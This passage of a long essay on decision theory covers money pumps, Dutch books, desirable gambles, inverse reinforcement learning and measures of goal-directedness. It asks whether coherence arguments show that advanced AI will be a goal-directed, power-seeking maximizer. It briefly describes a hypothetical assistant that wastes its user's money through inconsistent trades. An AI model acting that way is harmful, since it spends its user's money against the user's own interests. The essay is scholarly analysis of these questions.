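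Bewley's theorem about preferences does not cover an agent with no strict preferences, because the version that infers utilities from preferences assumes that some consequence is strictly better than another, much as Savage does in P5. But the inertia rule still applies to such an agent. It makes an agent with the identity relation, which compares no two different options, as inert as a universally indifferent one. A universally indifferent agent that instead accepted anything not strictly worse would soon spend its $100. A constant utility function permits either rule.

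Bewley also discusses agents with no goals. If a rational person is one who acts to achieve his objectives, he writes, then "a person without objectives is both rational and irrational". He compares this to the fact that any statement is true of an empty set. The same applies to the rock, which has no objective to pursue or fail to pursue.

### Swapping one thing for another

Yudkowsky claimed in an online discussion that an agent without a preference between two things will not object if someone swaps one for the other. The commenter cfoster0 replied that incomparability differs from indifference here.

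Bewley's rule supports this reply. Under it, a woman who can't compare a Fabergé egg with her wedding album will keep whichever she has, and may even refuse to swap the egg for the album and a dollar. But the rule also allows an indifferent agent to refuse a swap that offers no improvement. So an even swap can't distinguish indifference from incomparability, but adding a dollar can, as in the sweetening test.

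When the woman has the egg, she refuses to trade it for the album and a dollar, and when she has the album, she refuses to trade it for the egg and a dollar. Nobody could pump money out of her with these trades, because she would refuse them. But an observer could mistake each refusal for a fixed strict preference for the item she has over the other item with a dollar. Since she does prefer either item with a dollar to the same item alone, the observer would then conclude that her preferences form a cycle.

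Yudkowsky's claim is about a rule of behaviour, that agents accept any swap that does not make them strictly worse off. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, each thing it accepts under this rule is at least as good as the last, so it can't end up with anything worse than it started with. An agent with some preferences and some gaps can end up with something worse by following the rule, and the money pump against incomplete preferences exploits this. But an agent with no strict preferences cannot end up with something it likes less, whether it accepts every swap or none.

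### Refusing all bets

Dutch books use bets to exploit inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Her prices imply a probability of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, but these probabilities should add up to 1.

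According to *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017), the statistician Bruno de Finetti used this idea in 1937 to justify the laws of probability. He considered a person rational if she chooses odds that no set of bets can turn into a sure loss.

An old objection to Dutch book arguments is that someone with wildly inconsistent beliefs could refuse every bet. She would then never lose money to a bookmaker, so the threat of a Dutch book seems to give her no reason to change her beliefs.

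Defenders of the argument can reply that de Finetti's subject has to name odds. In the usual version, she names the price she considers fair for each ticket, and the bookmaker decides whether she buys or sells at that price. The odds are supposed to measure her beliefs, and refusing to bet leaves those beliefs unmeasured without making them consistent. This reply is reasonable if she has a fair price in mind, but weaker if she has no definite view about rain and names a number only because she has to.

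Frank Ramsey, who developed a similar approach in the 1920s, argued that nobody can avoid betting, even by staying away from bookmakers. Someone who goes to the station is betting that the train will run, and if she thought it unlikely enough, she would stay at home. But this argument depends on her wanting to get somewhere, because something that wants nothing, such as a rock, has nothing to gain or lose from the train.

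Neither reply applies to the rock, because it has no odds to name and nothing it does depends on a belief. The universally indifferent agent that accepts every trade will buy both tickets for 90 cents each and lose 80 cents, even if it assigns probabilities of 0.3 to rain and 0.7 to no rain. Its beliefs satisfy the laws of probability, but the prices it pays do not reflect them because it does not care about the money. A Dutch book is therefore evidence of inconsistent beliefs only if the agent values the stakes.

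Refusing every bet is also bad for someone who wants money, because she turns down bets she could not lose. A later theory makes this observation an axiom.

### Desirable gambles

Benavoli and colleagues credit the theory of desirable gambles to work by Peter Williams in 1975 and Peter Walley in 1991. The theory starts from the set of gambles a person would accept and provides a test of whether that set is reasonable. She doesn't have to name a single price for each bet. A gamble on a coin toss is a pair of numbers, her gain or loss on heads followed by her gain or loss on tails. The gamble (−1, 2) costs her $1 on heads and pays her $2 on tails.

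Benavoli and colleagues use these axioms:

1. Accepting partial gains: she accepts every gamble that cannot lose.
2. Avoiding sure loss: she accepts no gamble that is certain to lose at least some fixed amount. With a coin, this means a gamble that loses on both heads and tails.
3. Scaling: if she accepts a gamble, she also accepts any positive multiple of it.
4. Additivity: if she accepts two gambles, she also accepts their sum.

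They add a technical closure axiom, under which she accepts a gamble if she would accept it no matter how small a bonus were added. They say that rationality does not require this axiom, but that it helps connect the theory to probability.

Under scaling and additivity, each extra dollar is equally valuable, which is only roughly true of real money. Theorists therefore usually measure gains and losses in utility, but for small sums we can use dollars.

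Suppose someone thinks the coin is fair. She accepts (−0.1, 1) and (1, −0.1), since each risks 10 cents to win a dollar. By the closure axiom, she also accepts (−1, 1), which is exactly fair. She ends up accepting every gamble whose two numbers add up to zero or more, including (1.5, −1). If she also accepted (−2, 0.5), additivity would require her to accept the sum of those two gambles, (−0.5, −0.5). She would lose 50 cents either way, so the two gambles would form a Dutch book against her.

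Someone who knows nothing about the coin accepts only gambles that cannot lose. She takes (1, 0), a free ticket that pays $1 on heads, but refuses both (−0.01, 100) and (100, −0.01). She satisfies every axiom. *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) calls the set of gambles she accepts the vacuous model and says it is usually taken to represent complete ignorance.

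Her highest buying price and lowest selling price are as far apart as possible. She won't pay anything for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, because it might be worthless, and she won't sell one for less than $1, because it might pay out. For the person who thinks the coin is fair, both prices are 50 cents.

An agent that accepts no gambles avoids sure loss. It also satisfies scaling and additivity, because these axioms apply only to gambles it accepts. But it violates the axiom of accepting partial gains, because it refuses (1, 0) and even (1, 1), which pays a dollar however the coin lands. An agent that accepts every gamble satisfies that axiom but accepts (−1, −1), a sure loss.

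| Agent | Gambles it accepts | Accepts partial gains | Avoids sure loss | Scaling and additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the coin is fair | Those whose two numbers add up to at least 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knows nothing about the coin | Those that cannot lose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts nothing | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts everything | All | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two agents may have the same constant utility function, but they violate different axioms when their gains and losses are measured in money. A person who knows nothing about the coin responds to almost any risky bet as a rock would, but she does so because she lacks information. She would take a free ticket, and the rock would not.

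The theory can also be used to extend an incomplete list of acceptable gambles. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) describes looking for the smallest coherent set that contains the gambles a person has already accepted. If she has accepted none, this is the set of gambles that cannot lose. The procedure thus treats her silence as ignorance, which is sensible if she wants money and has not yet considered any bets. Applied to a rock, it would attribute to the rock a desire for money that we have no reason to think it has.

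Under Benavoli and colleagues' axioms, someone who is certain that the coin will land tails may accept (−1, 0), because she does not expect to pay the dollar. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) is stricter. It requires a person to avoid partial loss, so she may not accept a gamble that can lose but cannot gain. An agent that accepts no gambles also meets this requirement.

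Benavoli and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement for accepting gains, because it can be hard to tell whether a gamble could lose. For example, a gamble that pays 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴, where x and y are unknown numbers, can never lose, because the expression equals (2x² − 2y² + xy)² + (y² + 2xy)², and squares are never negative. But a person might not notice this, so under the weaker requirement she must accept any gamble that she can efficiently recognise as safe. She may then refuse some free gains, but not a free dollar on heads, since she only has to check that neither payoff is negative.

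In a related version of the theory, presented in *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (2018), a gamble is desirable only if a person strictly prefers it to the zero gamble, which changes nothing. The zero gamble is never desirable, because no gamble is strictly preferred to itself. The theory also requires any gamble that sometimes gains and never loses to be desirable. A universally indifferent agent strictly prefers no gamble to the zero gamble, so it violates this requirement whether it accepts every bet or refuses them all.

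According to the paper, this requirement follows from the meaning of desirability. That is plausible if the numbers measure utility, but then a free dollar is worth (0, 0) to an agent with constant utility, and the agent can refuse it without violating the requirement. Such an agent violates the requirement only if the numbers measure dollars, which brings back the money standard.

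## Utility functions that fit any behaviour

A constant utility function makes every option optimal, so an observer can't use it to predict what an agent will do. Suppose an object has twenty chances to move and never does. A constant function is consistent with this, and also with the other 1,048,575 sequences of moving and staying. If we also assume that the object picks at random among equally good options, the observed sequence has a probability of about one in a million, compared with a probability of 1 under the theory that the object never moves. Economists and computer scientists both encountered this problem when they tried to infer preferences from behaviour, and both had to exclude the constant function.

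### Consumers who always want a little more

Economists use revealed-preference theory to test whether a utility function could explain a consumer's purchases. The data are the prices she faced on several occasions and what she bought each time. A utility function explains her purchases if she never bought one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another with higher utility. A constant function explains any purchases, because it gives every bundle the same utility.

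The tests developed by Sydney Afriat in 1967 and Hal Varian in 1982 therefore assume local non-satiation, which means that for any bundle, some bundle very close to it is better.

Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. A shopper buys one apple and two oranges in the first week, then two apples and one orange in the second. She spends $5 each time, although the other week's bundle would have cost only $4.

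In the first week she could have bought the second bundle and kept a dollar. If she always wants a little more of something, she could have used that dollar to improve on the second bundle, so she strictly prefers the first bundle to the second. By the same reasoning, her purchase in the second week shows that she strictly prefers the second bundle to the first. No utility function with local non-satiation can explain both purchases.

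Afriat's theorem expresses this in numbers. It looks for a utility U for each bundle and a positive number λ for each week, which measures how much an extra dollar would be worth to her. Here the theorem requires:

- U(first bundle) ≤ U(second bundle) − λ₂
- U(second bundle) ≤ U(first bundle) − λ₁

Adding these gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible if both are positive. If both could be zero, giving the two bundles the same utility would satisfy both conditions. So the requirement that an extra dollar be worth something rules out the constant function.

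Local non-satiation has a similar purpose to Savage's P5 but is much stronger. P5 requires only one strict preference, while local non-satiation requires that every bundle have a better one nearby. An object that has $5 and buys nothing violates local non-satiation, which implies that it would prefer some other bundle it could afford. This does not show that the object is inconsistent. The theory was designed for consumers who want goods, so an object that wants none is outside its scope.

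### Rewards that make every policy optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from sequences of actions, much as revealed-preference theory infers preferences from purchases. It starts with a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation, and looks for a reward function that would make the policy optimal. In a 2000 paper that formalised the problem, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution. If the reward is the same whatever the agent does, every policy is optimal, including the observed one.

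An agent can be in one of two places, left or right. At each step it can stay or cross over, and it receives the reward of the place where it is. A reward one step later counts for 90% as much. The agent's policy is to go left and stay there. Following this policy is worth 0.9 × (left reward − right reward) more than deviating for one step, so the policy is optimal whenever the left reward is at least as large as the right.

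Rewards of 5 and 5 pass, with an advantage of zero. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one would exclude them, but Ng and Russell found this unsatisfying because nearly constant rewards would still pass. Rewards of 1 and 0.999, for instance, give an advantage of 0.0009. They proposed choosing the reward function, within set limits, that makes the observed action better than the next-best action by as much as possible. This rule for choosing among explanations favours a clear goal, such as rewards of 1 and 0, but the behaviour itself does not support one explanation over another.

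A rock in this example would stay on whichever side it started. Staying is optimal only if the reward on that side is at least as large as the reward on the other. Since this must hold for both sides, the two rewards must be equal. If rewards depend only on place and the rock could have moved, only a constant reward function fits its behaviour.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* reaches the same conclusion about agents that care only about the final state. If every state is reachable from every other, always staying put is optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. The post sets this case aside as trivial. If their values differ, it says that staying put reveals inconsistent preferences, because the agent chooses left over right on one occasion and right over left on another. By that standard, a rock is either trivially coherent or incoherent, since it always stays put.

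Both results assume that the rock could have moved. A real rock arguably has only one option, and the only available option is optimal under any utility function. The rock's behaviour would then fit a utility function that values diamonds as well as it fits a constant one.

Later research has examined how much more an observer could learn. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered agents that may be bad at getting what they want, so an observer has to infer both a reward function and a way of planning. Applied to a rock, their argument allows at least three explanations:

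- It plans perfectly and is rewarded for lying still.
- It always makes the worst possible choice and is rewarded for doing anything else.
- It ignores its rewards, which could be anything.

They showed that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because degenerate explanations like these are among the simplest.

An observer can learn more by assuming that an agent makes mistakes in a regular way. In a common model, the agent chooses better options more often. On a standard scale, it chooses an option whose utility is higher by 1 about 73% of the time against one alternative. In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues showed that under this model behaviour determines the reward function except for certain changes, such as adding a bonus for entering a place and taking it back on leaving. Under this model, an agent with constant utility chooses each option equally often. A rock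 that could move but never does would contradict that prediction, and would seem to have an extremely strong preference for lying still. An observer could therefore interpret the same stillness as complete indifference or as a very strong desire, depending on their assumptions about rewards and mistakes.

### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah used a different function to argue that coherence implies little about behaviour. After each possible history of events, the function assigns a utility of 1 to the action the agent would take and 0 to any other. The agent therefore gets the highest possible score at every step, whatever it does. A simpler version assigns 1 to the whole history that the agent actually produces and 0 to all others.

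In the step-by-step version, a twitching robot whose battery is about to run out might score more in total by pausing to plug itself in, since it would lose one point but could then twitch for many more steps. To prevent this, we can give it zero at every step after it first departs from its usual behaviour, or assume that it runs forever whatever it does.

Shah's examples included a robot that only twitches and an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". Both maximize expected utility under his construction, but neither seems to be pursuing a goal, and nothing suggests that they would seek power. He concluded that getting from coherence to dangerous, goal-directed AI requires further assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees that "coherence alone is not informative" about what goals advanced AI systems will have or how they will act.

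A rock can now have either of two utility functions. In the table, we assume that the rock could move if it "chose" to, and that the constructed function depends only on the rock's own movements.

| | Constant function | Constructed function |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of lying still | 5 | 1 |
| Utility of moving | 5 | 0 |
| Behaviour that maximizes utility | Anything | Only lying still |
| An offered swap that requires it to move | It may accept or refuse | It must refuse |
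| Dominated options | None | Every option except lying still |
| Strict preferences, as P5 requires | None | Lying still over moving |

Suppose someone offers the rock $100 to roll over. With the constant function, accepting and refusing are equally good. With the constructed function, rolling over gives a utility of 0 in every state of the world and lying still gives 1, so rolling over is strictly dominated. No payment could change this, because the constructed function assigns no value to money.

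The constructed function does predict that the rock will lie still, but only because the observer wrote that prediction into it. If the rock rolled down a hill, the observer could write another function that assigned utility 1 to rolling, and could do the same after any other behaviour. A constant function never needs revising because it rules nothing out.

The first premise of the coherence argument is about agents that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility. If an observer may use utility functions over whole histories and judges only by behaviour, no such agents exist, so the premise is vacuously true. The conclusion that advanced AI systems will be representable as maximizing expected utility is then also true, but it is equally true of rocks.

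### What the preferences are about

Whether a series of trades exploits an agent depends on what the agent cares about. An ice-cream trader might pay a few cents to swap vanilla for strawberry, a few more to swap strawberry for chocolate, and a few more to get vanilla again. If she cares about flavours and money, she has been exploited, because she has the same ice cream and less money. But she has not been exploited if she cares about sequences of trades and likes this one best.

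Thornley's definition of dominance in *There are no coherence theorems* allows for this, because it counts only respects "that the agent cares about". Seeing the trader lose money is therefore not enough to show that she did worse in a respect she cares about.

Richard Ngo makes the distinction more precise in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Preferences can be about world-states, which are snapshots of the world, or about world-trajectories, which are complete histories. Someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return has spent $150 to end up where she began. That looks incoherent if she cares about where she is, but not if she wanted a round trip. Grace gives an everyday example, in which an airline boasts of money-pumping a customer who flew to Paris and back.

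Allowing only preferences about world-states would rule out Shah's function, but Ngo points out that it would also rule out some sensible goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world would show whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be missing or false. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

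A further problem is that nobody returns to exactly the same world-state. The traveller is older when she gets back to San Francisco and has new memories. If such differences can matter to her, her choices never form a true cycle. An observer can find a cycle only by deciding which differences to ignore. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is not a useful predictor of real-world behaviour, and prefers an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness.

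According to *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the point of coherence is to ask whether a system maximizes utility over a restricted set of things, especially things far in time from the decision. The post compares this with electric fields. Suitable charges can produce almost any field, but only some fields are possible in empty space, away from the charges. Similarly, an agent that values its own immediate actions can do anything, while one that acts now for a distant result is much more constrained.

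This is a reasonable way to give coherence some content, and it excludes the constructed function, which rewards the rock for what it is doing now. But it requires a separate argument that advanced AI systems will care about distant results. One argument is that developers train systems by grading results, so training would remove a preference for going round in circles. That is plausible for many systems, but it relies on facts about training that are not part of any coherence theorem, and it doesn't apply to a rock, which isn't trained.

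### Replies from Fernandez and Grace

Ronny Fernandez accepted that Shah's construction works, but thought it didn't explain why people describe some things as maximizers. He proposed that a system is goal-directed for an observer when treating it as an expected-utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. A person can often predict a chess program's next move by asking what would help it win, which is much easier than working through its code by hand, but people don't predict a bottle cap's behaviour this way.

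To make this less dependent on the observer, Fernandez considered the shortest computer program that predicts a system's behaviour. For a twitching robot, a program could print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that used Shah's utility function would have to model the world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch, and select the actual one. It would be longer and predict no better. For a rock, the short program prints "stays still", and neither the constant nor the constructed function improves on it. The length of the shortest program can depend on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference has a fixed limit.

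Shah replied that the observer-based version applies too widely. Many people without technical knowledge understand their laptops best as pursuing goals, but they need not worry that their laptops will take over the world. Fernandez answered that a mouse also counts as goal-directed without being dangerous, and that the danger increases with the power of the optimizer that best models the system. His proposal still explains well why it is unhelpful to call a rock a maximizer, but it is less helpful for predicting what a system will do in situations nobody has observed.

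One of Grace's two objections to Shah's argument is that it concerns what is logically possible, whereas people worried about AI need to know what is probable. Coherence may leave every behaviour possible and still make some behaviours more likely than others.

Her other objection is that an agent has to be coherent given the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer's ability to rationalize its behaviour is not enough. She describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. A utility function that values agreeing to things, for example, could make this sequence ideal. But if the program actually prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs them inconsistently,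 it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standard.

She also compares two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying sitting together, while the couple in the other cannot agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but for different reasons, and the second will probably leave once the argument is over.

An indifferent object and one with a preferential gap might both stay still, like the two cars, but their inner workings might distinguish them. Observers of a rock lack this evidence, because a rock has no inner workings that resemble those of either object.

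Grace's answer needs an account of which inner features count as preferences, and she acknowledges that this is unclear. She suggests it may depend on whether a feature tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. This test again relies on behaviour, but it includes what a system would do in circumstances other than its actual ones.

### When attributing a goal is informative

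The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that one could treat a lectern in a lecture hall as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. The lectern does exactly what such an agent would do, but Dennett objected that this description does not help us predict its behaviour, since we already knew it would stay where it was. In his view, it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to something when doing so lets us predict much that we otherwise could not. The lectern's supposed desire is essentially Shah's construction, and the same objection applies to a rock.

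In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned a similar idea into a statistical comparison of two kinds of hypothesis about a system's behaviour. A device produces outputs from inputs by a fixed rule, while an agent acts to achieve a goal. For a rock, the hypothesis of a device that always does nothing gives the observed behaviour a probability of 1. An agent hypothesis can at best match this, and its initial probability is spread over many possible goals, so the comparison should favour the device hypothesis.

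In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a test based on interventions. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse that goes left for cheese would learn to go right if someone moved the cheese. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, so reducing the flow was not its goal.

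The test also rules out the constructed function. If lying still began to cause floods or earn money, the rock would not move. Shah's function can be rewritten to fit that behaviour too, but the test depends on whether the behaviour changes, so a rewritten function is not evidence of agency. An agent with a constant function would also have no need to adapt, so the test cannot distinguish indifference from having no preferences and classifies both as an absence of agency.

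*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) scores a utility function by how much better it predicts an agent's choices than random guessing does. The predictions assume that the agent chooses higher-utility options more often, with whatever degree of reliability fits its choices best.

If a rock has two options, lying still and moving, random guessing and the constant function both give lying still a probability of one half, so the constant function scores zero. The constructed function can give lying still a probability as close to 1 as we like, so its improvement over random guessing approaches one bit per choice, the highest possible score with two options.

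The result changes if only locations can have utility. Suppose the rock always stays put, and is on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A function that favours the left might give staying on the left a probability of 80% and staying on the right 20%. Its average score is half of log₂(0.8/0.5) plus half of log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −0.32 bits, which is worse than guessing. The best fit treats left and right as equally likely choices and scores zero. If the rock has no option to move, there is nothing to predict, so every utility function scores zero.

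The measure therefore gives the sensible answer about the constant function automatically, but it does not exclude Shah's function. MacDermott and colleagues let the investigator specify a utility function, a class of them, or the variables that utility may depend on. This choice largely determines the result for a rock, as it does in the argument about the ice-cream trader.

In a 2025 study of language models, Tom Everitt and colleagues measured a slightly different property, how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given. They estimated those abilities from simpler subtasks and found that most of the models did not use them fully. A rock has no abilities to use, so the ratio of what it achieves to what it could achieve would be zero divided by zero. That ratio is undefined, so it makes no sense to ask whether a rock tries hard enough.

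### Language models that pick the first option

Researchers now attribute utility functions to language models by asking them what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then fitted a utility to each outcome so that a larger difference in utility meant a more reliable choice. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. These models were clearly not choosing at random, since coin tosses would produce cycles in 25% of triples (two of the eight possible patterns).

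Some models, however, pick whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by presenting each pair in both orders and combining the answers. A model that always picks the first option then chooses each option half the time, so it counts as indifferent. If it does this for every pair, the fitted utility function is constant.

This is a sensible way to treat ties. A person who is indifferent between two cans on a shelf may take the nearer one, and a model may use position in the same way. But a model that flips a coin for each answer also gets equal utilities, and so might one that cannot compare the options or one that ignores their content. Sweetening one option could help to separate these cases. A model that picks the first option when both are $10, but takes $11 over $10 in either order, seems to use position to break ties. If a model picks the first option even when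 it is $10 and the second is $10,000, position explains its answers better than any attitude to money.

The format also makes preferential gaps hard to detect, because a model must answer "A" or "B" even if it cannot compare the options. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could instead say that they did not know.

Other researchers have questioned how stable such answers are. Ariba Khan and colleagues found in 2025 that models' apparent cultural values varied considerably with question format, and that small changes of method could alter evaluation results. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) describes research in which language models widely violated standard axioms but complied substantially better when they generated more reasoning before answering. Andrews also cites Chadwick and colleagues, who observed in 2025 that incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences leave models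 directly open to Dutch books and money pumps.

Goldstein goes further in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, arguing that a language model's preferences are guaranteed to be intransitive when it is prompted to choose between actions, because it works by predicting the next word. This claim is harder to assess by counting cycles, because the count depends on how an observer turns the model's answers into preferences.

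The model that always picks the first option shows how large this effect can be. When asked to choose between X and Y, then Y and Z, then Z and X, with the options in that order, it picks X, then Y, then Z, so its choices form a cycle. Asking each question in both orders and combining the answers removes the cycle and leaves a constant utility function.

The order of the options also determines whether the model accepts trades. When "trade" comes first, it accepts every offer, like the agent that spent $100 on swapping an apple back and forth. When "keep what you have" comes first, it refuses every offer and is as inert as a rock. A constant utility function is consistent with both patterns but predicts neither, whereas the rule "pick the first option" predicts every answer.

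## Agents with some preferences and some gaps

Thornley and Yudkowsky disagree less about rocks than about agents that have definite preferences about some things but can't compare others. The woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album is such an agent.

### The money pump for completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against incomplete preferences in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it in his book. The money pump uses three options, A, A− and B. The agent strictly prefers A to A−, a soured version of A, and has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. For the woman, A could be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album.

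She starts with the egg and the dollar, and she knows in advance that she will face two choices:

1. At the first node, she can keep the egg and the dollar or exchange both for the album.
2. If she takes the album, she reaches a second node, where she can keep it or exchange it for the egg alone.

At the first node, she doesn't strictly prefer what she has to the album, so her preferences permit the exchange. At the second node, she doesn't strictly prefer the album to the egg, so her preferences permit that exchange too. If she makes both exchanges, she ends up with only the egg, although she could have kept the dollar as well by refusing the first offer.

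She can avoid ending up with the egg alone if she can predict her own choices. If she knows that she would take the egg at the second node, the first node is a choice between the egg with a dollar and the egg alone, so she refuses to trade. If she knows that she would keep the album, she can safely trade. But she may not know, because her preferences don't settle the second choice.

Suppose she will toss a coin at the second node. Under the two utility functions that represented her preferences earlier, the egg with a dollar has utilities of 5 and 2, the egg alone 4 and 1, and the album 1 and 4. Accepting the first offer then has an expected utility of 2.5 under both functions. That is worse than keeping the egg and the dollar under the first function but better under the second, so she has a gap and may accept. Half the time she will lose her dollar. She would have done better to toss the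 coin at the first node, between keeping what she had and taking the album for good, because that has an expected utility of 3 under both functions.

Thornley calls this pump non-forcing. The agent's preferences permit each step that leads to the loss but never require one, whereas Gustafsson's coffee drinker had to pay her penny. The pump cannot start with a rock, because a rock has no preferences that would make one option a soured version of another.

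*Money-Pump Arguments* also offers money pumps for transitivity and independence, and an argument for continuity that Gustafsson considers almost a money pump. All three assume completeness, so they apply to an agent with gaps only if the pump for completeness succeeds.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley answers that an agent with gaps can follow a policy of never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. Under this policy, if the woman gives up the egg and the dollar for the album, she will then refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Refusing does not go against her preferences, because she doesn't strictly prefer the egg to the album.

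He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what trades it will face, and can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account when making earlier ones. If an agent lacks this knowledge or ability, he says, we can blame its losses on that rather than on its preferences.

The policy would be less attractive if following it sometimes required the agent to choose against a preference. Thornley argues by contradiction that this never happens. Suppose an agent strictly prefers X to Y, has turned down X, and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y, so the agent must choose Z. This goes against a preference only if the agent strictly prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it also strictly prefers X to Z. Both remaining options would be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X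 when it could.

A commenter on Thornley's essay tried to exploit an agent that does not meet the first assumption. The agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It picks C over A, then pays a penny to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would see that picking C leads to A minus two pennies, and would pick A instead. So this agent also avoids the money pump, although Thornley's proof does not cover it.

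Another commenter thought Thornley had really shown that avoiding dominated strategies "doesn't come for free". An agent can avoid them by having complete preferences or, without complete preferences, by knowing its future trades, reasoning backward and keeping to a policy. Thornley agreed.

### An agent that trades apples and bananas

Yudkowsky had asked for an example of what such an agent does when it faces different inputs. Eapi, the commenter who called the rock a Rorschach test, suggested an agent that could serve as one. It considers one basket of fruit at least as good as another if it has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas. It therefore strictly prefers two apples to one, but has a gap between a banana and any number of apples. It also follows Thornley's policy.

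To make its behaviour definite, suppose it accepts every exchange that its preferences and the policy permit.

| History | Has now | Is offered in exchange | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with two apples | Two apples | One banana | Accepts |
| Gave up two apples for a banana | One banana | One apple | Refuses |
| Started with one banana | One banana | One apple | Accepts |

The agent responds differently in the last two cases, although it has the same fruit and receives the same offer. An agent that maximizes a utility function over baskets could respond in both ways only if a banana and an apple had equal utility. But two apples have higher utility than one, so such a maximizer would not have given up two apples for a banana. The agent therefore can't be represented as maximizing the utility of its fruit, but it never turns down a basket that it strictly prefers to the one it ends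 up with. This seems to be the kind of example Yudkowsky wanted.

Charlie Steiner and Lucius Bushnaq objected that an agent that behaves this way effectively has complete preferences. They are partly right. After giving up two apples for a banana, the agent refuses to trade the banana for a single apple, just as it would if it had always valued a banana at two apples or more. Each choice further restricts its later ones, and within one series of trades it may look exactly like a maximizer. But these restrictions come from its history. An agent with the same preferences that started with the banana trades it for an apple, which a maximizer that valued bananas so highly would not do.

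One could include the history in the outcome, so that an apple is worth less to an agent that once gave up two. A utility function over these more detailed outcomes fits all three rows. However, Shah's construction showed that with enough detail a utility function can fit any behaviour. Gustafsson also rejects this approach in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it irrational to care whether one could have kept something better. By that standard, the last two rows show the same choice, and the agent chooses inconsistently but still loses nothing.

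A related complaint was that an agent with a single gap differs only trivially from a maximizer. Thornley accepted this for a single gap, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies. Eapi's agent has a gap between any two baskets if each contains more of some fruit than the other basket does.

### Gustafsson's objection

Thornley's policy requires the agent to consider options that are no longer available, which Gustafsson thinks a rational agent should not do. He defends Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. At the second node, the woman can reach the album and the egg. In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson argued that she has no reason at that point to rule out the egg, since the album is not better. He added that the policy was not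 new. He criticises it in his book, where he calls it the Conservative Approach to resolute choice (sticking to a plan).

The principle is plausible in ordinary cases. Someone who has missed a fast train should not refuse a slower one because the fast one would have been better. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Decision-Tree Separability is very restrictive because it leaves agents with no memory. This overstates the assumption, because an agent could remember everything it had turned down and regard it as irrelevant. But the pump works only if the woman's memory makes no difference to what she may choose.

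Gustafsson may be right that rational agents must have complete preferences, but this would not help the coherence argument about AI very much. That argument needs the prediction that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and Thornley notes that this is a different claim. If developers or training remove behaviour that causes losses, they could stop the pump either by filling the gaps in a system's preferences or by having it keep track of what it has turned down. The second kind of system might be irrational by Gustafsson's standard, but it would not lose the dollar, so avoiding losses would be no reason to change it further.

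### Uncertain offers and free money

Michael St Jules raised a different problem, which arises when an agent learns something between two choices, and Thornley amended his policy in response. For example, suppose the woman can give up the egg and the dollar for a coin toss. She gets the album on heads, and a choice between the egg alone and nothing on tails. She may take the gamble, because it is worth 2.5 under both of her utility functions. If the coin lands tails, she should obviously take the egg, but the original policy forbids both options because both are worse than the egg and the dollar she turned down.

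A natural fix is to compare whole plans as they looked before the toss. The plan "toss the coin, and take the egg on tails" was not strictly worse than keeping the egg and the dollar, so she may carry it out, even though one of its results is worse.

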